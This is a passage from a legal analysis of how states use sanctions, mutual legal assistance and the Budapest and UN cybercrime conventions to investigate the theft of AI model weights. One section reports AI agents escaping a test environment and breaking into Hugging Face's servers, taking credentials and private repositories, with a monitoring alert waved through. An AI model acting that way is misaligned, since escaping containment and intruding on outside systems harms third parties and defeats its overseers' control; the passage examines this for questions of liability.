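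On October 19, 2026, before the appeals were decided, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against significant theft of trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; its seed investor, MiraclePlus; and three entities tied to MiraclePlus by ownership or control. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, lists the measures against the MiraclePlus funds: a freeze on property, a ban on all transactions except importing goods, and restrictions on loans, bank transfers and investment. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

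Sanctions reached companies in China without help from Chinese authorities and without proof that anyone meant to benefit China's government. But sanctions do not produce evidence. Freezing Zhisuan's property gives the FBI no access to its servers, so a state that wants to find out whether a stolen model is running there would still need MLA.

### Which charge should a request rest on?

If prosecutors had charged Ding only with economic espionage, the August ruling would have left them with no conviction. A could face the same problem if the engineer copies the weights in a couple of hours and the evidence of a link to D's intelligence agency dates from months later. Trade-secret theft requires proof that the engineer meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the copying would harm the owner. Both are much easier to show from the copying itself.

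Dual criminality is also hard to establish for economic espionage when the requested state benefited from the theft. China's article 219-1 punishes people who steal secrets for recipients outside China. Suppose the requested state has a similar law, and its officials imagine the same theft taking place on their own territory. The recipient would be their own government, which is not foreign, so they could conclude that there is no offence. To find one, they would have to reverse the roles of the two states, and nothing in the conventions' conduct test clearly requires them to.

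US prosecutors have used trade-secret theft charges even where a foreign government was a likely customer. Peter Williams, an Australian executive at the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight tools for exploiting unknown software flaws. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) reports that a Russian broker in the case publicly advertised to customers including the Russian government. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026).

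By contrast, the Justice Department pursued an economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, for 15 years. It permanently dropped the charges in July 2026, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports.

The main reason to include espionage is that A may not be able to add it later. Under the rule of speciality, a state may try a person only for the offences for which the other state surrendered them. Espionage also carries up to 15 years per count in US law, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft. But A loses little by leaving espionage out of a request for evidence, because the server records in B are the same whichever charge A chooses, and 10 years is far above the UN Convention's threshold for a serious crime. The request should rest on trade-secret theft and give enough factual detail for B to identify a matching offence in its own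 law. It should add illegal access if the engineer got past a barrier, and data interference if the engineer deleted logs.

### When no person intended the taking

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios does not mention stolen weights, but a similar intrusion could easily reach some, because customers store private models on such platforms. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

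If a person had done this, it would be illegal access in almost any country. But both conventions require states to punish illegal access only when it is intentional, and OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests. A court cannot try an AI model. If no human meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, their entry was probably not a crime of illegal access in either state, and so would not satisfy dual criminality.

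Prosecutors may not need to prove that a defendant intended to cause damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that crashed thousands of computers. He had not meant to cause the damage, but a US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. Someone who tells an agent to fetch a rival's weights is in the same position as Morris, even if the agent chooses the method. OpenAI's staff were in a different position because they set the agents a test.

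The staff's knowledge also matters. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. That may have been a mistake, but carelessness is not intent, and nothing in Axios' account suggests that they foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. English law allows a jury to find intent where a person knew that a result was virtually certain. A developer that kept running an agent after watching it break into one outside system after another would be much closer to meeting that test.

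Corporate liability does not clearly fill the gap. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention covers a company whose poor supervision made an offence possible, but only if a natural person committed the offence for the company's benefit. A state could go further in its own law and punish companies for failing to control their agents, but it would then need the requested state to have a comparable offence.

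Investigators will seldom know any of this at the start, because an agent's intrusion can look like a human hacker's in the victim's logs. A state can in good faith request help on suspicion of illegal access, and should ask for the agent's instructions and activity records as well as the usual connection logs. Investigators could also use those records to test a thief's claim that the software was to blame. If the records show that the intrusion was an accident, the criminal case may end, and MLA treaties generally do not cover the civil or regulatory inquiries that remain. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, but a state official's subpoena has no legal force of its own in another country.

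An accidental taking can still lead to a crime later. Section 1832 also punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a stolen trade secret and intends to profit from it at the owner's expense. It is unclear whether a secret taken only by a machine counts as stolen, but the section also covers secrets obtained "without authorization". If employees found another laboratory's weights among an agent's downloads and decided to use them, a prosecutor could cite that human decision in a request for legal assistance.

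## What must a state do under the Budapest Convention?

State B must help State A "to the widest extent possible", but much of that help depends on B's own law. B has to preserve data quickly when A asks, and it must be able to search servers on its territory for A. The convention sets no deadline for handing over the evidence.

The treaty, formally the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), has 82 parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China or Russia. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The two states that had signed but not ratified it at that time were South Africa and Ireland, where US cloud companies run large data centres. Another 13 had invitations to join. States outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the convention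 need an invitation, and every existing party must agree to it.

### The first call

A can start by calling B's 24/7 contact point. Article 35 requires B to have trained and equipped staff available at all hours to give immediate assistance. This covers technical advice, preserving data, collecting evidence, explaining B's legal requirements and locating suspects. B decides which office hosts the contact point, such as a police cybercrime unit or the justice ministry. B's law determines whether the staff can take these steps themselves or have to get another authority to act. A can ask about the server and the engineer's connecting flight in the same call, but this assistance covers only locating the engineer, not arresting them.

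If the weights are still leaving the server, A will want B to cut the connection, but Article 35 does not list this among its measures. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, a commentary published with the convention, contact points are expected to give technical advice on stopping an attack. B's law determines whether anyone there can order the hosting company to disconnect a customer that night.

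### Preserving the data

A should send a preservation request under article 29 straight away. The request must identify the authority making it, the offence, the data and how the data relates to the offence. It must also summarise the facts, explain why preservation is necessary, give any information A has about who holds the data or where it is stored, and state that A intends to make a formal request for the data.

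B must then take "all appropriate measures" to preserve the data quickly, though the convention sets no deadline in hours. Apart from the narrow reservation on dual criminality, B may refuse only if it considers the offence political or expects harm to its essential interests. B's law determines the method. The drafters preferred B to order the hosting company not to delete the data, because officials then see none of it until a formal request succeeds, but B may use a search warrant instead.

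B must preserve the data for at least 60 days, which is in effect A's deadline for sending a formal request. If the request arrives within that period, B must keep the data until it decides on the request. If B uses a domestic preservation order, article 16 limits each order to 90 days but lets B allow renewals, so A should ask when the order expires and who will renew it.

Preservation works better for logs than for weights. A customer who still has the password can run the model or send another copy abroad despite an order not to delete the file. The hosting company may also be working with the thief, or the thief may control the server directly. If B believes a preservation order would fail or alert the suspect, it must tell A promptly. A can then decide whether to take the risk or ask for a search instead.

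According to the Council of Europe commentary, the convention does not oblige service providers to keep records of their subscribers or to check that customers give their real names, so some of these records may never have existed. An engineer who rented a server under a false name may be easier to identify from the payment.

### Finding the next server

Article 30 covers communications that pass through several countries. While preserving traffic data at state A's request, state B may discover that a service provider in another state helped transmit the communication. B must then quickly give A enough traffic data to identify that provider and the route. A does not have to wait for the outcome of its formal request. B may withhold the data only if the request concerns what B considers a political offence, or if B considers that disclosure would likely harm its essential interests.

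Traffic data includes the origin, destination, time, size and duration of a communication. This helps trace weights, because a transfer of about one terabyte to a single address should stand out in the records of a small rented server. Traffic data does not include the files' contents, so the disclosure would show A where a large transfer went but would not prove that it contained the model.

Article 30 covers only providers involved in "the communication" that A asked B to preserve. The engineer's upload from A to B ended at B's server, so sending the files on to C was arguably a separate communication, even if it began minutes later. A can avoid this argument by asking B to preserve records of both the upload and everything that left the server afterwards.

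Article 30 refers to a provider in another "State" rather than another party, so B must identify the hosting company in C even though C has not joined the convention. A would then know which company to ask about.

If the server in B is still in use, A can also ask B to record new traffic data as it is generated. Article 33 requires B to do this at least for offences where its own police could use the same measure. Intercepting the content of communications is more intrusive, and article 34 requires it only as far as B's treaties and laws permit.

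### The formal request

A usually needs a formal MLA request to get the server's contents and evidence for a trial. Articles 25 and 31 require B to assist, on an expedited basis if the data is particularly vulnerable to loss, but the Convention does not define "expedited". B's law and any applicable MLA treaty set most of the conditions for assistance, including what a judge must see before authorising a search.

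If A and B already have an MLA treaty, they normally use its procedures. Otherwise article 27 provides a basic set:

- The central authorities deal with each other directly. In an urgent case, A's judges or prosecutors can write to their counterparts in B, with a copy to B's central authority.
- B must follow any procedure A specifies, unless it is incompatible with B's law. A could ask for a sworn statement from the technician who copied the disk, for instance, even if B's courts would not need one.
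- B must give reasons if it refuses or postpones help, and must tell A about anything likely to cause a significant delay.
- B may postpone help that would prejudice its own investigation. Before refusing or postponing, it must consider giving part of the help or attaching conditions.

Whichever procedure applies, B must accept an urgent request sent by email if the connection is secure enough, though it may ask for formal confirmation afterwards.

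In its request, A should ask separately for customer and payment records, connection logs and a copy of the disk. B's law may allow a simple production order for the records and logs but require a search warrant for the disk. If A asks for everything together, the records and logs may have to wait for the warrant.

### What A may collect without asking B

Article 32 allows A to access data in another country without that country's permission in two situations. One is when the data is publicly available, wherever it is stored. If somebody posts the weights for anyone to download, as happened with LLaMA, A's police may download them too.

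Police may also access data stored in another party state without that state's permission if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data gives "lawful and voluntary consent". The engineer rented the server in B, so A's police could probably log in with the engineer's genuine consent. The convention does not specify whether consent counts as voluntary if a suspect gives it in return for a lighter charge.

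The laboratory's consent is probably not enough. The weights are its trade secret, but it did not rent the server and has no lawful way to log in. The hosting company may have the password to the underlying machine, but its authority to disclose a customer's files depends on its contract and B's law. Under the Council of Europe commentary, who may consent likewise depends on the circumstances and the applicable law.

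The consent rule covers only data located in another party's territory, so it would not apply to the server in C, even if the engineer gave A the password. The drafters could not agree on general rules for accessing computers in other countries, so they authorised access in the two situations they all accepted and neither authorised nor prohibited it in others. A would therefore have to justify logging in to the server in C under general international law.

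### Can B lock the stolen copy?

Article 19 requires each party to give its authorities the power to search computers on its territory. They must be able to seize the hardware, copy the data, keep it intact and "render inaccessible or remove" the data on the searched system. Article 31 lets one party ask another to "seize or similarly secure" data. The drafters meant "similarly secure" to include removing data or making it inaccessible. We infer from the two articles that a party can ask another to block access to the stolen weights as well as copy them for evidence.

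The commentary mentions encryption as one way of blocking access to data. It suggests using this power where data is dangerous or illegal, such as computer viruses, bomb-making instructions or child sexual abuse material. Model weights are not clearly similar to these examples, although a capable model without its safeguards could be dangerous. But the text of article 19 does not limit the power to such material, and a stolen file on the suspect's server is an ordinary target for seizure.

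According to the Council of Europe commentary, a locked copy of the data continues to exist, and the authorities can return it to the suspect after the case. A laboratory will want B to destroy the copy, and an acquittal on a technical point should not return the weights to the engineer. The convention has no provisions on assistance with confiscation, so permanent deletion would need a basis in B's law or another treaty.

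The engineer may have encrypted the files. Article 19 requires B to have the power to order people who understand a system or its security to provide reasonable help, which can include disclosing a password. The commentary mainly refers to system administrators. Whether B could use the power against the engineer would depend on B's protection against self-incrimination.

B's powers also stop at its own border. If investigators searching the server find an open connection to another machine in B, article 19 requires B to let them extend the search to that machine. It does not authorise them to follow a connection to C and lock the second copy.

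States have implemented these powers in different ways. The committee that represents the convention's parties reviewed 74 of them in *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention on the search and seizure* (Council of Europe, 2024). The review examined whether each country relied on general search powers, specific powers for computer data or both, according to *CoE Report on Search and Seizure of Stored Computer Data* (Wahl, 2025). The committee recommended that parties make their powers detailed and specific enough to satisfy article 19. If B has only a general power to seize objects, its police may have to remove the hosting company's disks, which could disrupt other customers and make a judge more hesitant to approve the search.

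### The Second Additional Protocol

The Council of Europe adopted a Second Additional Protocol in November 2021 to speed up this process. It also provides for joint investigation teams. It would help A mainly in identifying the engineer and tracing the transfers:

| Article | What A could do | What it would not provide |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ask a domain registrar in B who registered a website | A guaranteed answer, since B only has to permit disclosure |
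| 7 | Order a service provider in B to disclose a subscriber's identity and payment details | Connection logs or stored files |
| 8 | Have B enforce an order for subscriber or traffic data | Stored files |
| 9 | Get stored data quickly through the 24/7 network in an emergency | Help when no person is in danger |
| 10 | Make an emergency MLA request | Help when no person is in danger |

Under article 8, B must make reasonable efforts to serve the order on the provider within 45 days. The provider then has up to 20 days to produce subscriber information and up to 45 days to produce traffic data. The total is at most 65 days for subscriber information and 90 days for traffic data, if B serves the order on time and A has included everything B needs.

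The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety. Commercial loss from a stolen model would not qualify. Evidence that the thief was using the model to prepare an attack on a hospital probably would qualify, but a general fear of misuse probably would not.

Direct orders may still involve B's officials. The entry *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the declarations of Hungary and Costa Rica. Both countries require a prosecutor, judicial authority or other independent body to issue or supervise an order for subscriber information, and they require A to notify their prosecutors whenever it sends one to a provider on their territory. Costa Rica may tell the provider to consult prosecutors before disclosing anything.

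The protocol is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page showed four in mid-November 2026. Eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records that Serbia and Japan ratified in 2023. Hungary followed in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified.

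After a fifth ratification, three months would have to pass before the protocol took effect on the first day of the following month. If a fifth state ratified in December 2026, the protocol would take effect on April 1, 2027, and only between the states that had ratified it. In a July 2026 foreword, the president of Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, still expected it to take effect that August.

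### How long does a formal reply take?

In 2014, the committee of the convention's parties found that MLA requests took six to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, an Australian law firm's summary. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States averaged about ten months.

The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) drew on replies and comments from 42 states. Most could not say how many requests for computer data they sent or received. States used direct police contact roughly 10 to 50 times as often as MLA, though the information they got that way was often unusable in court. Authorities often abandoned investigations instead of making a formal request. Response times understate the problem because they leave out cases in which investigators never made a formal request.

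More recent evidence also indicates that the process is slow. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) covers 2024 and draws on exchanges with police, judicial authorities and service providers. Police officers who answered its survey largely considered MLA too lengthy. Judicial authorities inside and outside the EU said that formal channels were often too slow and complex, and that the data they wanted was sometimes gone because retention periods were short. These are practitioners' assessments, and the report's summary does not quantify the delay. Prosecutors still have little besides the range from 2014 to plan with.

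The same report shows why investigators prefer to go directly to companies. In its sample of 303,289 requests from EU authorities in 2024, 76% succeeded. But Google and Meta received 82% of the requests, and both have specialist teams to answer them. A small hosting company in B may have no such team and may refuse to give a foreign police force anything without a local court order.

### A timeline for the stolen model

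Suppose the engineer uploads one terabyte to B at one gigabit per second, which takes about 2.2 hours, and then sends the files to C at the same speed. The laboratory notices 12 hours after the upload began. B's hosting company normally deletes its connection logs after 14 days, and C's after 30.

These retention periods and the times at which people act are invented. The 60-day minimum comes from article 29, and the last two rows use the response times from 2014.

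| Time since the upload began | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | The first copy is complete | B has the weights |
| 4.4 hours | The second copy is complete | Locking B's server can no longer contain the theft |
| 12 hours | A calls B's 24/7 contact | B learns of the theft |
| Day 1 | B's hosting company preserves its logs | The 60-day minimum begins |
| Day 3 | B tells A about the hosting company in C | A has a lead but no shared treaty with C |
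| Day 30 | C's hosting company deletes its logs | The trail to D may end |
| Day 45 | B receives A's formal request | B must keep preserving the data until it decides |
| Day 61 | The 60-day minimum ends | B could have let the logs go if A had not sent its request |
| About day 228 | A gets a reply if B takes six months | A may have evidence against the engineer |
| About day 775 | A gets a reply if B takes 24 months | The model in use may be obsolete |

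Even the six-month reply takes nearly 2,000 times as long as the first transfer, but the evidence in B survives the delay because B preserved it on the first day. How soon the laboratory notices the theft matters more. If it notices on day 20, B's logs will have been deleted six days earlier, and even an immediate response from the 24/7 contact cannot recover them.

The 14-day period may be generous, since the drafters warned in 2001 that service providers often held traffic data for only hours or days. A laboratory that monitors outgoing transfers and calls the police the same night helps the investigation more than a faster MLA treaty would. It should also keep its own record of the destination address so that A can name the server in its first request.

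If the protocol were in force between A and B, A could send an order for traffic data on day 3 and should have the logs by about day 93. It could have the customer's details by about day 68, but would still need the slower formal procedure to get the files on the disk.

None of this would save the logs in C, because the convention does not require C to preserve anything. A knows by day 3 where to look, and the hosting company does not delete the logs until 27 days later. Unless C chooses to help, A's investigators may never find out that the weights went on to D.

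## What does the 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime add?

If State A had been a party to the UN Convention, the treaty would have required State C to preserve the logs that A lost on day 30. The Convention gives states outside the Budapest Convention a treaty for exchanging evidence of computer crime, and it also covers electronic evidence of other serious crimes. But it is not yet in force, and it creates duties only between states that have joined.

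Russia circulated a first draft of the convention in 2017. The General Assembly voted 79 to 60 in 2019 to open negotiations, despite opposition from the United States and Europe, and adopted the treaty by consensus on December 24, 2024 (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*). Russia had wanted it to cover "extremism" and "subversion" (Meduza, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*), but the adopted treaty is about hacking and fraud. Much of it closely follows the Budapest Convention.

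### Two layers of cooperation

The first layer covers the offences that articles 7 to 17 require every party to create, including illegal access, interception, data interference, fraud and money laundering. For these offences, parties must give one another the full range of help in the treaty, from witness statements to confiscation. MLA is available whatever the maximum sentence, so unauthorised access under Britain's Computer Misuse Act would qualify even though it carries at most two years in prison.

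The second layer covers electronic evidence of any "serious crime". Article 2 of the treaty, as printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), defines this as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Suppose the laboratory were in D, so that both countries involved were parties to the Convention. An engineer copies weights they are allowed to access for work and sends them to the server in C. The engineer has not broken in or damaged any data, so the first layer probably does not apply. But if trade-secret theft is punishable by ten years in prison in D, it is a serious crime, and D can ask C for the connection logs and a copy of the disk. D probably could not use the Convention to have C question the technician who set up the server, because the second layer covers only electronic evidence.

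If D's maximum sentence were three years, C would have no obligation to D under the second layer. Some real laws fall below the threshold. Switzerland punishes the betrayal of a trade secret with up to three years in prison. Germany's usual maximum is also three years, but it rises to five if the offender discloses the secret knowing that somebody will use it abroad. A German request should therefore describe the foreign buyer as well as the copying.

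The convention is less clear about an offence that carries ten years in the requesting state and three in the requested state, because Article 2 does not specify whose law counts. The requesting state's sentence seems the natural measure, because that state is prosecuting the case. Article 35 also deals separately with the requested state's law, through a dual criminality test that compares conduct, not sentences. The requested state could still dispute this reading. A drafting history and a legislative guide might help, but the UN's crime office was still developing both in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

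The Budapest Convention has no such threshold. The UN Convention requires each party to empower its own police to collect electronic evidence of any crime, but the duty it imposes to share that evidence is narrower. C's police might therefore be able to search the server for evidence of a three-year offence without having to do so for D.

### How a request would work

If two parties have no MLA treaty with each other, article 40 provides procedures much like those in the Budapest Convention. C must act on D's request "as soon as possible" and take account of any deadline for which D gives reasons, so D should state when the hosting company will delete its logs. C must consult D before refusing on most grounds and must give reasons if it refuses.

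D can also require C to keep the request secret, except where C must disclose it to carry it out. If C cannot keep it secret, it must promptly tell D. Secrecy matters if the hosting company is friendly with the thief.

The two conventions differ in several details that would affect a search for stolen weights:

| Matter | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic evidence | Any crime | Convention offences and serious crimes |
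| 24/7 network | Advice, preservation, evidence and locating suspects | The same, plus data to avert an emergency |
| Preservation | At least 60 days | At least 60 days; the requesting state may ask for an extension |
| Identifying the next service provider | A provider in any other state | A provider in another party |
| Collecting traffic data live | A duty to help, within limits | A duty to "endeavour" to help |
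| Police access without asking the other state | Public data, or data in another party with lawful consent | No provision |
| Confiscation | No provision on assistance | Convention offences only |

The row on service providers could matter most. Suppose C preserves traffic data for D and discovers that the weights arrived through a provider in B. Under the Budapest Convention's wording, C would have to identify that provider to D quickly. Article 43 of the UN Convention would not require this, because B is not a party, so D would have to wait for the result of its formal request.

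The Convention also has no equivalent of Budapest's rule on consent, so officers in D who had the engineer's password and genuine permission could not cite the Convention as authority for logging in to the server in C. Article 5 also denies parties any right to perform functions in another state that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities.

An emergency has the same narrow meaning as in Budapest's Second Additional Protocol, so the loss of a valuable model would not count.

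An interpretative note in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) includes investigations aimed at stopping an offence, so D could ask for help while the weights were still leaving its laboratory. But neither the note nor the article on the 24/7 network obliges C to cut the connection.

### Are copied weights property that a state can return?

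The UN Convention's chapter on recovering property looks promising for a laboratory that wants its stolen model back. Article 2 defines property as "assets of every kind", including intangible and virtual assets. On a plain reading, this definition covers model weights, since they are valuable and companies buy and sell access to them.

There are two arguments against this. The Convention defines "electronic data" separately from property and provides separate powers for seizing it, which suggests that a file is not property just because it is worth money. Confiscation also depends on each state's legal system, and some systems do not treat information as property. In the English criminal case *Oxford v. Moss*, the court held that the information in an exam paper was not property. The broad definition of property seems the better guide to the treaty's meaning, but a national court would apply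 national law.

An insider case has a more basic difficulty, because the duty to help with confiscation covers only proceeds of, and equipment used in, the offences in articles 7 to 17. Weights taken by a hacker who broke in could be the proceeds of illegal access, but if the engineer had permission to open them, they would probably be the proceeds of trade-secret theft, which those articles do not cover. Deleting the access logs afterwards would be data interference, but the weights would not be proceeds of that offence.

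The same distinction affects a company that acquires the model. Article 17 requires parties, subject to the basic concepts of their legal systems, to punish people who acquire or use property that they know to be the proceeds of crime. A company that knowingly bought weights from a hacker might therefore be laundering them. But under another interpretative note, laundering counts as a Convention offence only if the original crime falls under articles 7 to 16, so buying the same weights from the insider would not qualify.

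Even a successful request might not give the laboratory what it wants. Article 52 requires the requested state, when asked, to give "priority consideration" to returning confiscated property so that the requesting state can compensate victims or return the property to its owner. This works for money or a computer, but a laboratory that still has its weights wants the other copies destroyed.

Confiscation means permanently depriving someone of property, so a court could arguably confiscate a file by ordering its deletion. But the confiscating state disposes of property under its own law, and the article does not expressly prevent it from keeping a copy. A requesting state should try to agree on deletion and how to verify it before sending details that would help officials find the file.

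Recovering money is easier. If the theft is a Convention offence, courts can confiscate the money paid for the weights, other property of equal value, and income from running the model. A buyer who acted in good faith keeps its rights, so a company in D might argue that it believed the seller owned the model.

Where confiscation is unavailable, a state can still ask another to "seize or similarly secure" the files as electronic evidence, for serious crimes as well as offences under the UN Convention. As under the Budapest Convention, this could include locking the copy during the case.

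### Ratifications and reservations

The Convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications on December 4, 2026, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The signatories include Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States. SC Media reported that after the October 2025 signing ceremony in Hanoi, the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty".

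Signing the Convention does not oblige a state to answer requests. States can sign until December 31, 2026, and after that can join without signing first. According to Meduza, Russia planned to send the Convention to its parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations.

Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified the convention, all between February and April 2026. Their statements appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

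Azerbaijan criminalizes illegal access only when someone defeats a security measure to obtain data or with another dishonest or criminal intent, which the Convention permits. A thief who found weights in storage that had no password might therefore not commit this crime there, and Azerbaijan could refuse MLA for lack of dual criminality. Azerbaijan also punishes data interference only if it causes serious harm, which a prosecutor might struggle to show if a thief only wiped some logs.

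Viet Nam declared the treaty "non-self-executing", so its officials and courts need a basis in Vietnamese law before they can act. Such declarations are common and do not cancel a state's duty under international law. Viet Nam also declared that it will implement the Convention on the basis of cooperative agreements with other states and the principle of reciprocity. A requesting state might therefore find that Viet Nam expects a further agreement, or a promise of similar help in return, and would be wise to ask before an urgent case arises.

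Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, none of which matters for model theft. All three states also opted out of the clause that sends unresolved disputes to arbitration and then possibly to the International Court of Justice. If one of them denied that model weights are property, another party could not use that clause to get a binding ruling.

### Objections and safeguards

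The four-year threshold that covers trade-secret theft can also cover political cases, because each state sets its own penalties. If a government punishes online criticism with five years in prison, that criticism counts as a "serious crime", and the government could ask other parties for the critic's messages and account details.

FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from a US think tank, warns that Russia could use the treaty's vague terms and emphasis on mutual assistance to pressure Washington for help. The United States has no duty to assist under the treaty while it is not a party, but the warning is relevant to whether it should join and to the democratic states that have already signed.

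Several provisions partly address this objection. A state may refuse MLA for lack of dual criminality, and it need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Under article 6, nobody may interpret the Convention as permitting the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to delete that clause in the final session and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia voted for deletion, and Qatar and Viet Nam abstained.

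Article 24 requires safeguards under each party's law, including proportionality, and applies them to both foreign requests and domestic cases. Western governments called these safeguards crucial during the last round of talks, according to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo. The UN's human rights office objected that the article lets states decide when and how to apply them. Businesses noted that the Budapest Convention requires "adequate" protection and names specific human rights treaties, whereas the UN text refers generally to each state's obligations. Those obligations vary. China, for example, is not a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

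The Convention's safeguards are strongest when the requested state wants to refuse. They offer less protection to a dissident whose home and host governments are both willing to cooperate, because the Convention creates no court where that person could complain.

Technology companies worry that the convention puts their own secrets at risk. Article 28 lets a state order anyone who knows how a computer system works or how its data is protected to provide the information needed for a search. Microsoft argued that officials could use this power against technical staff travelling abroad. A coalition of companies described a scenario in which one state invents a criminal case to get another to demand access to a visiting security contractor's laptop.

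An AI laboratory has reason to take this seriously, because an engineer's knowledge of its security could help someone steal the weights. But the power covers only searches of systems in the state's own territory, and it extends only to what is reasonable. It could cover an engineer's laptop in a hotel there, but not a server in the engineer's home country. The Budapest Convention gives police a very similar power, although its parties can block states they distrust from joining. A laboratory's best protection is to send staff abroad without credentials or sensitive files.

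Security researchers wanted an explicit exemption from the offence of illegal access. The offence requires intentional access "without right", but not necessarily a dishonest purpose. It could therefore cover a researcher who finds that a laboratory has left weights on an open server, opens a file to confirm it and reports the problem. Authorised testing is not "without right", and the article on hacking tools exempts it, but this researcher had no authorisation. Article 53 only lists recognition of legitimate research among the preventive measures that states may take. Azerbaijan's narrower offence would protect this researcher better, though it makes help in a theft case less certain.

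Some criticism of the convention's offences goes too far. The articles on access, interception and interference apply only to intentional conduct, although two American defence lawyers argued that they contain no meaningful intent requirement. The adopted fraud article requires a loss of property and an intention to make a dishonest gain, as the Budapest Convention's does, despite critics' claims that it could catch researchers who deceive somebody during a test.

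The strongest argument for the Convention is that it could include countries outside the Budapest Convention. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo note that China, India and Russia have not joined Budapest and are unlikely to, while the UN's organised crime convention has 192 parties. Budapest therefore does not oblige those three countries to help investigate a server on their territory. Wider membership would give investigators an office to contact and a treaty duty to cite in more countries, though it would not ensure honest cooperation.

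### The protocol talks in January 2027

States are already discussing a supplementary protocol that could create more offences. A UN committee with a mandate to negotiate it will meet in Vienna from January 18 to 29, 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026).

Russia hopes to include the use of AI for unlawful purposes, unauthorised access to personal data, extremism and the "rehabilitation of Nazism" in the protocol to the convention, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. An offence of using AI for crime would not cover stealing an AI model.

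China's proposal is more relevant. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) lists intellectual property among the offences the proposal would add. If states defined that offence to include trade secrets, and the protocol extended the Convention's cooperation rules to it, a theft by an insider could move into the first layer. The four-year threshold would then no longer matter, and the parties could help one another confiscate the proceeds. China also proposes penalties for spreading false information with AI, so a state that wanted the intellectual property offence might have to negotiate over those penalties.

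Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States called the talks premature because the Convention is still untested. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap or urged restraint before states add offences. Such caution is sensible for ordinary cybercrime, but the list of offences does have a gap for insider theft of trade secrets. States could also address that gap by raising their maximum sentences to four years.

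The committee may make little progress in January because it failed to agree in early 2026 on rules of procedure for the future conference of parties, including how civil society groups may take part. GI-TOC, an organisation that researches organised crime, reports that discussion of protocols will have to wait until states settle those rules. The conference cannot consider adopting a protocol until the Convention has at least 60 parties. A protocol would bind only states that joined it separately.

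### States C and D, and why A gains nothing

In the original example, where the laboratory is in A, C can investigate the use of its server and ask D for the company's electronic records if the UN Convention is in force between C and D. C needs its own case, based on a Convention offence or a crime punishable by at least four years in prison. C might, for example, have a law against handling stolen trade secrets. But the Convention does not require C to open an investigation just because a laboratory in A has lost a model.

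A cannot send C a preservation request under the Convention, and C does not have to tell A that the weights went on to D. C can still help voluntarily.

A cannot easily obtain D's evidence through C either. Under article 40, C may not pass on evidence from D for use in other proceedings without D's consent. C also needs D's authorisation before transferring personal data from D to a third country. If B joined and A did not, the same rules would limit B. It could investigate its own part of the case, but could not simply forward what it received from C or D.

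If A had joined the convention before the theft, it could have sent C a preservation request on day 3, in time to save the logs. Trade-secret theft that carries a ten-year prison sentence would qualify as a serious crime. If the logs led to a service provider in D, C would have had to identify that provider to A quickly, without waiting for A's formal request, unless C had one of the treaty's grounds for refusal.

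A could then have asked D for the company's server records. D might have refused by claiming that disclosure would harm its essential interests, but it would have had to give A a reason.

If A joined the Convention after the theft, it would be too late to use it to preserve the logs held by C's hosting company. Once the Convention is in force, it binds a new party on the thirtieth day after that state deposits its ratification. Even if A deposited its ratification on day 3, the Convention would not bind it until day 33, three days after the company had deleted the logs.

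## What do bilateral treaties and direct orders to cloud companies cover?
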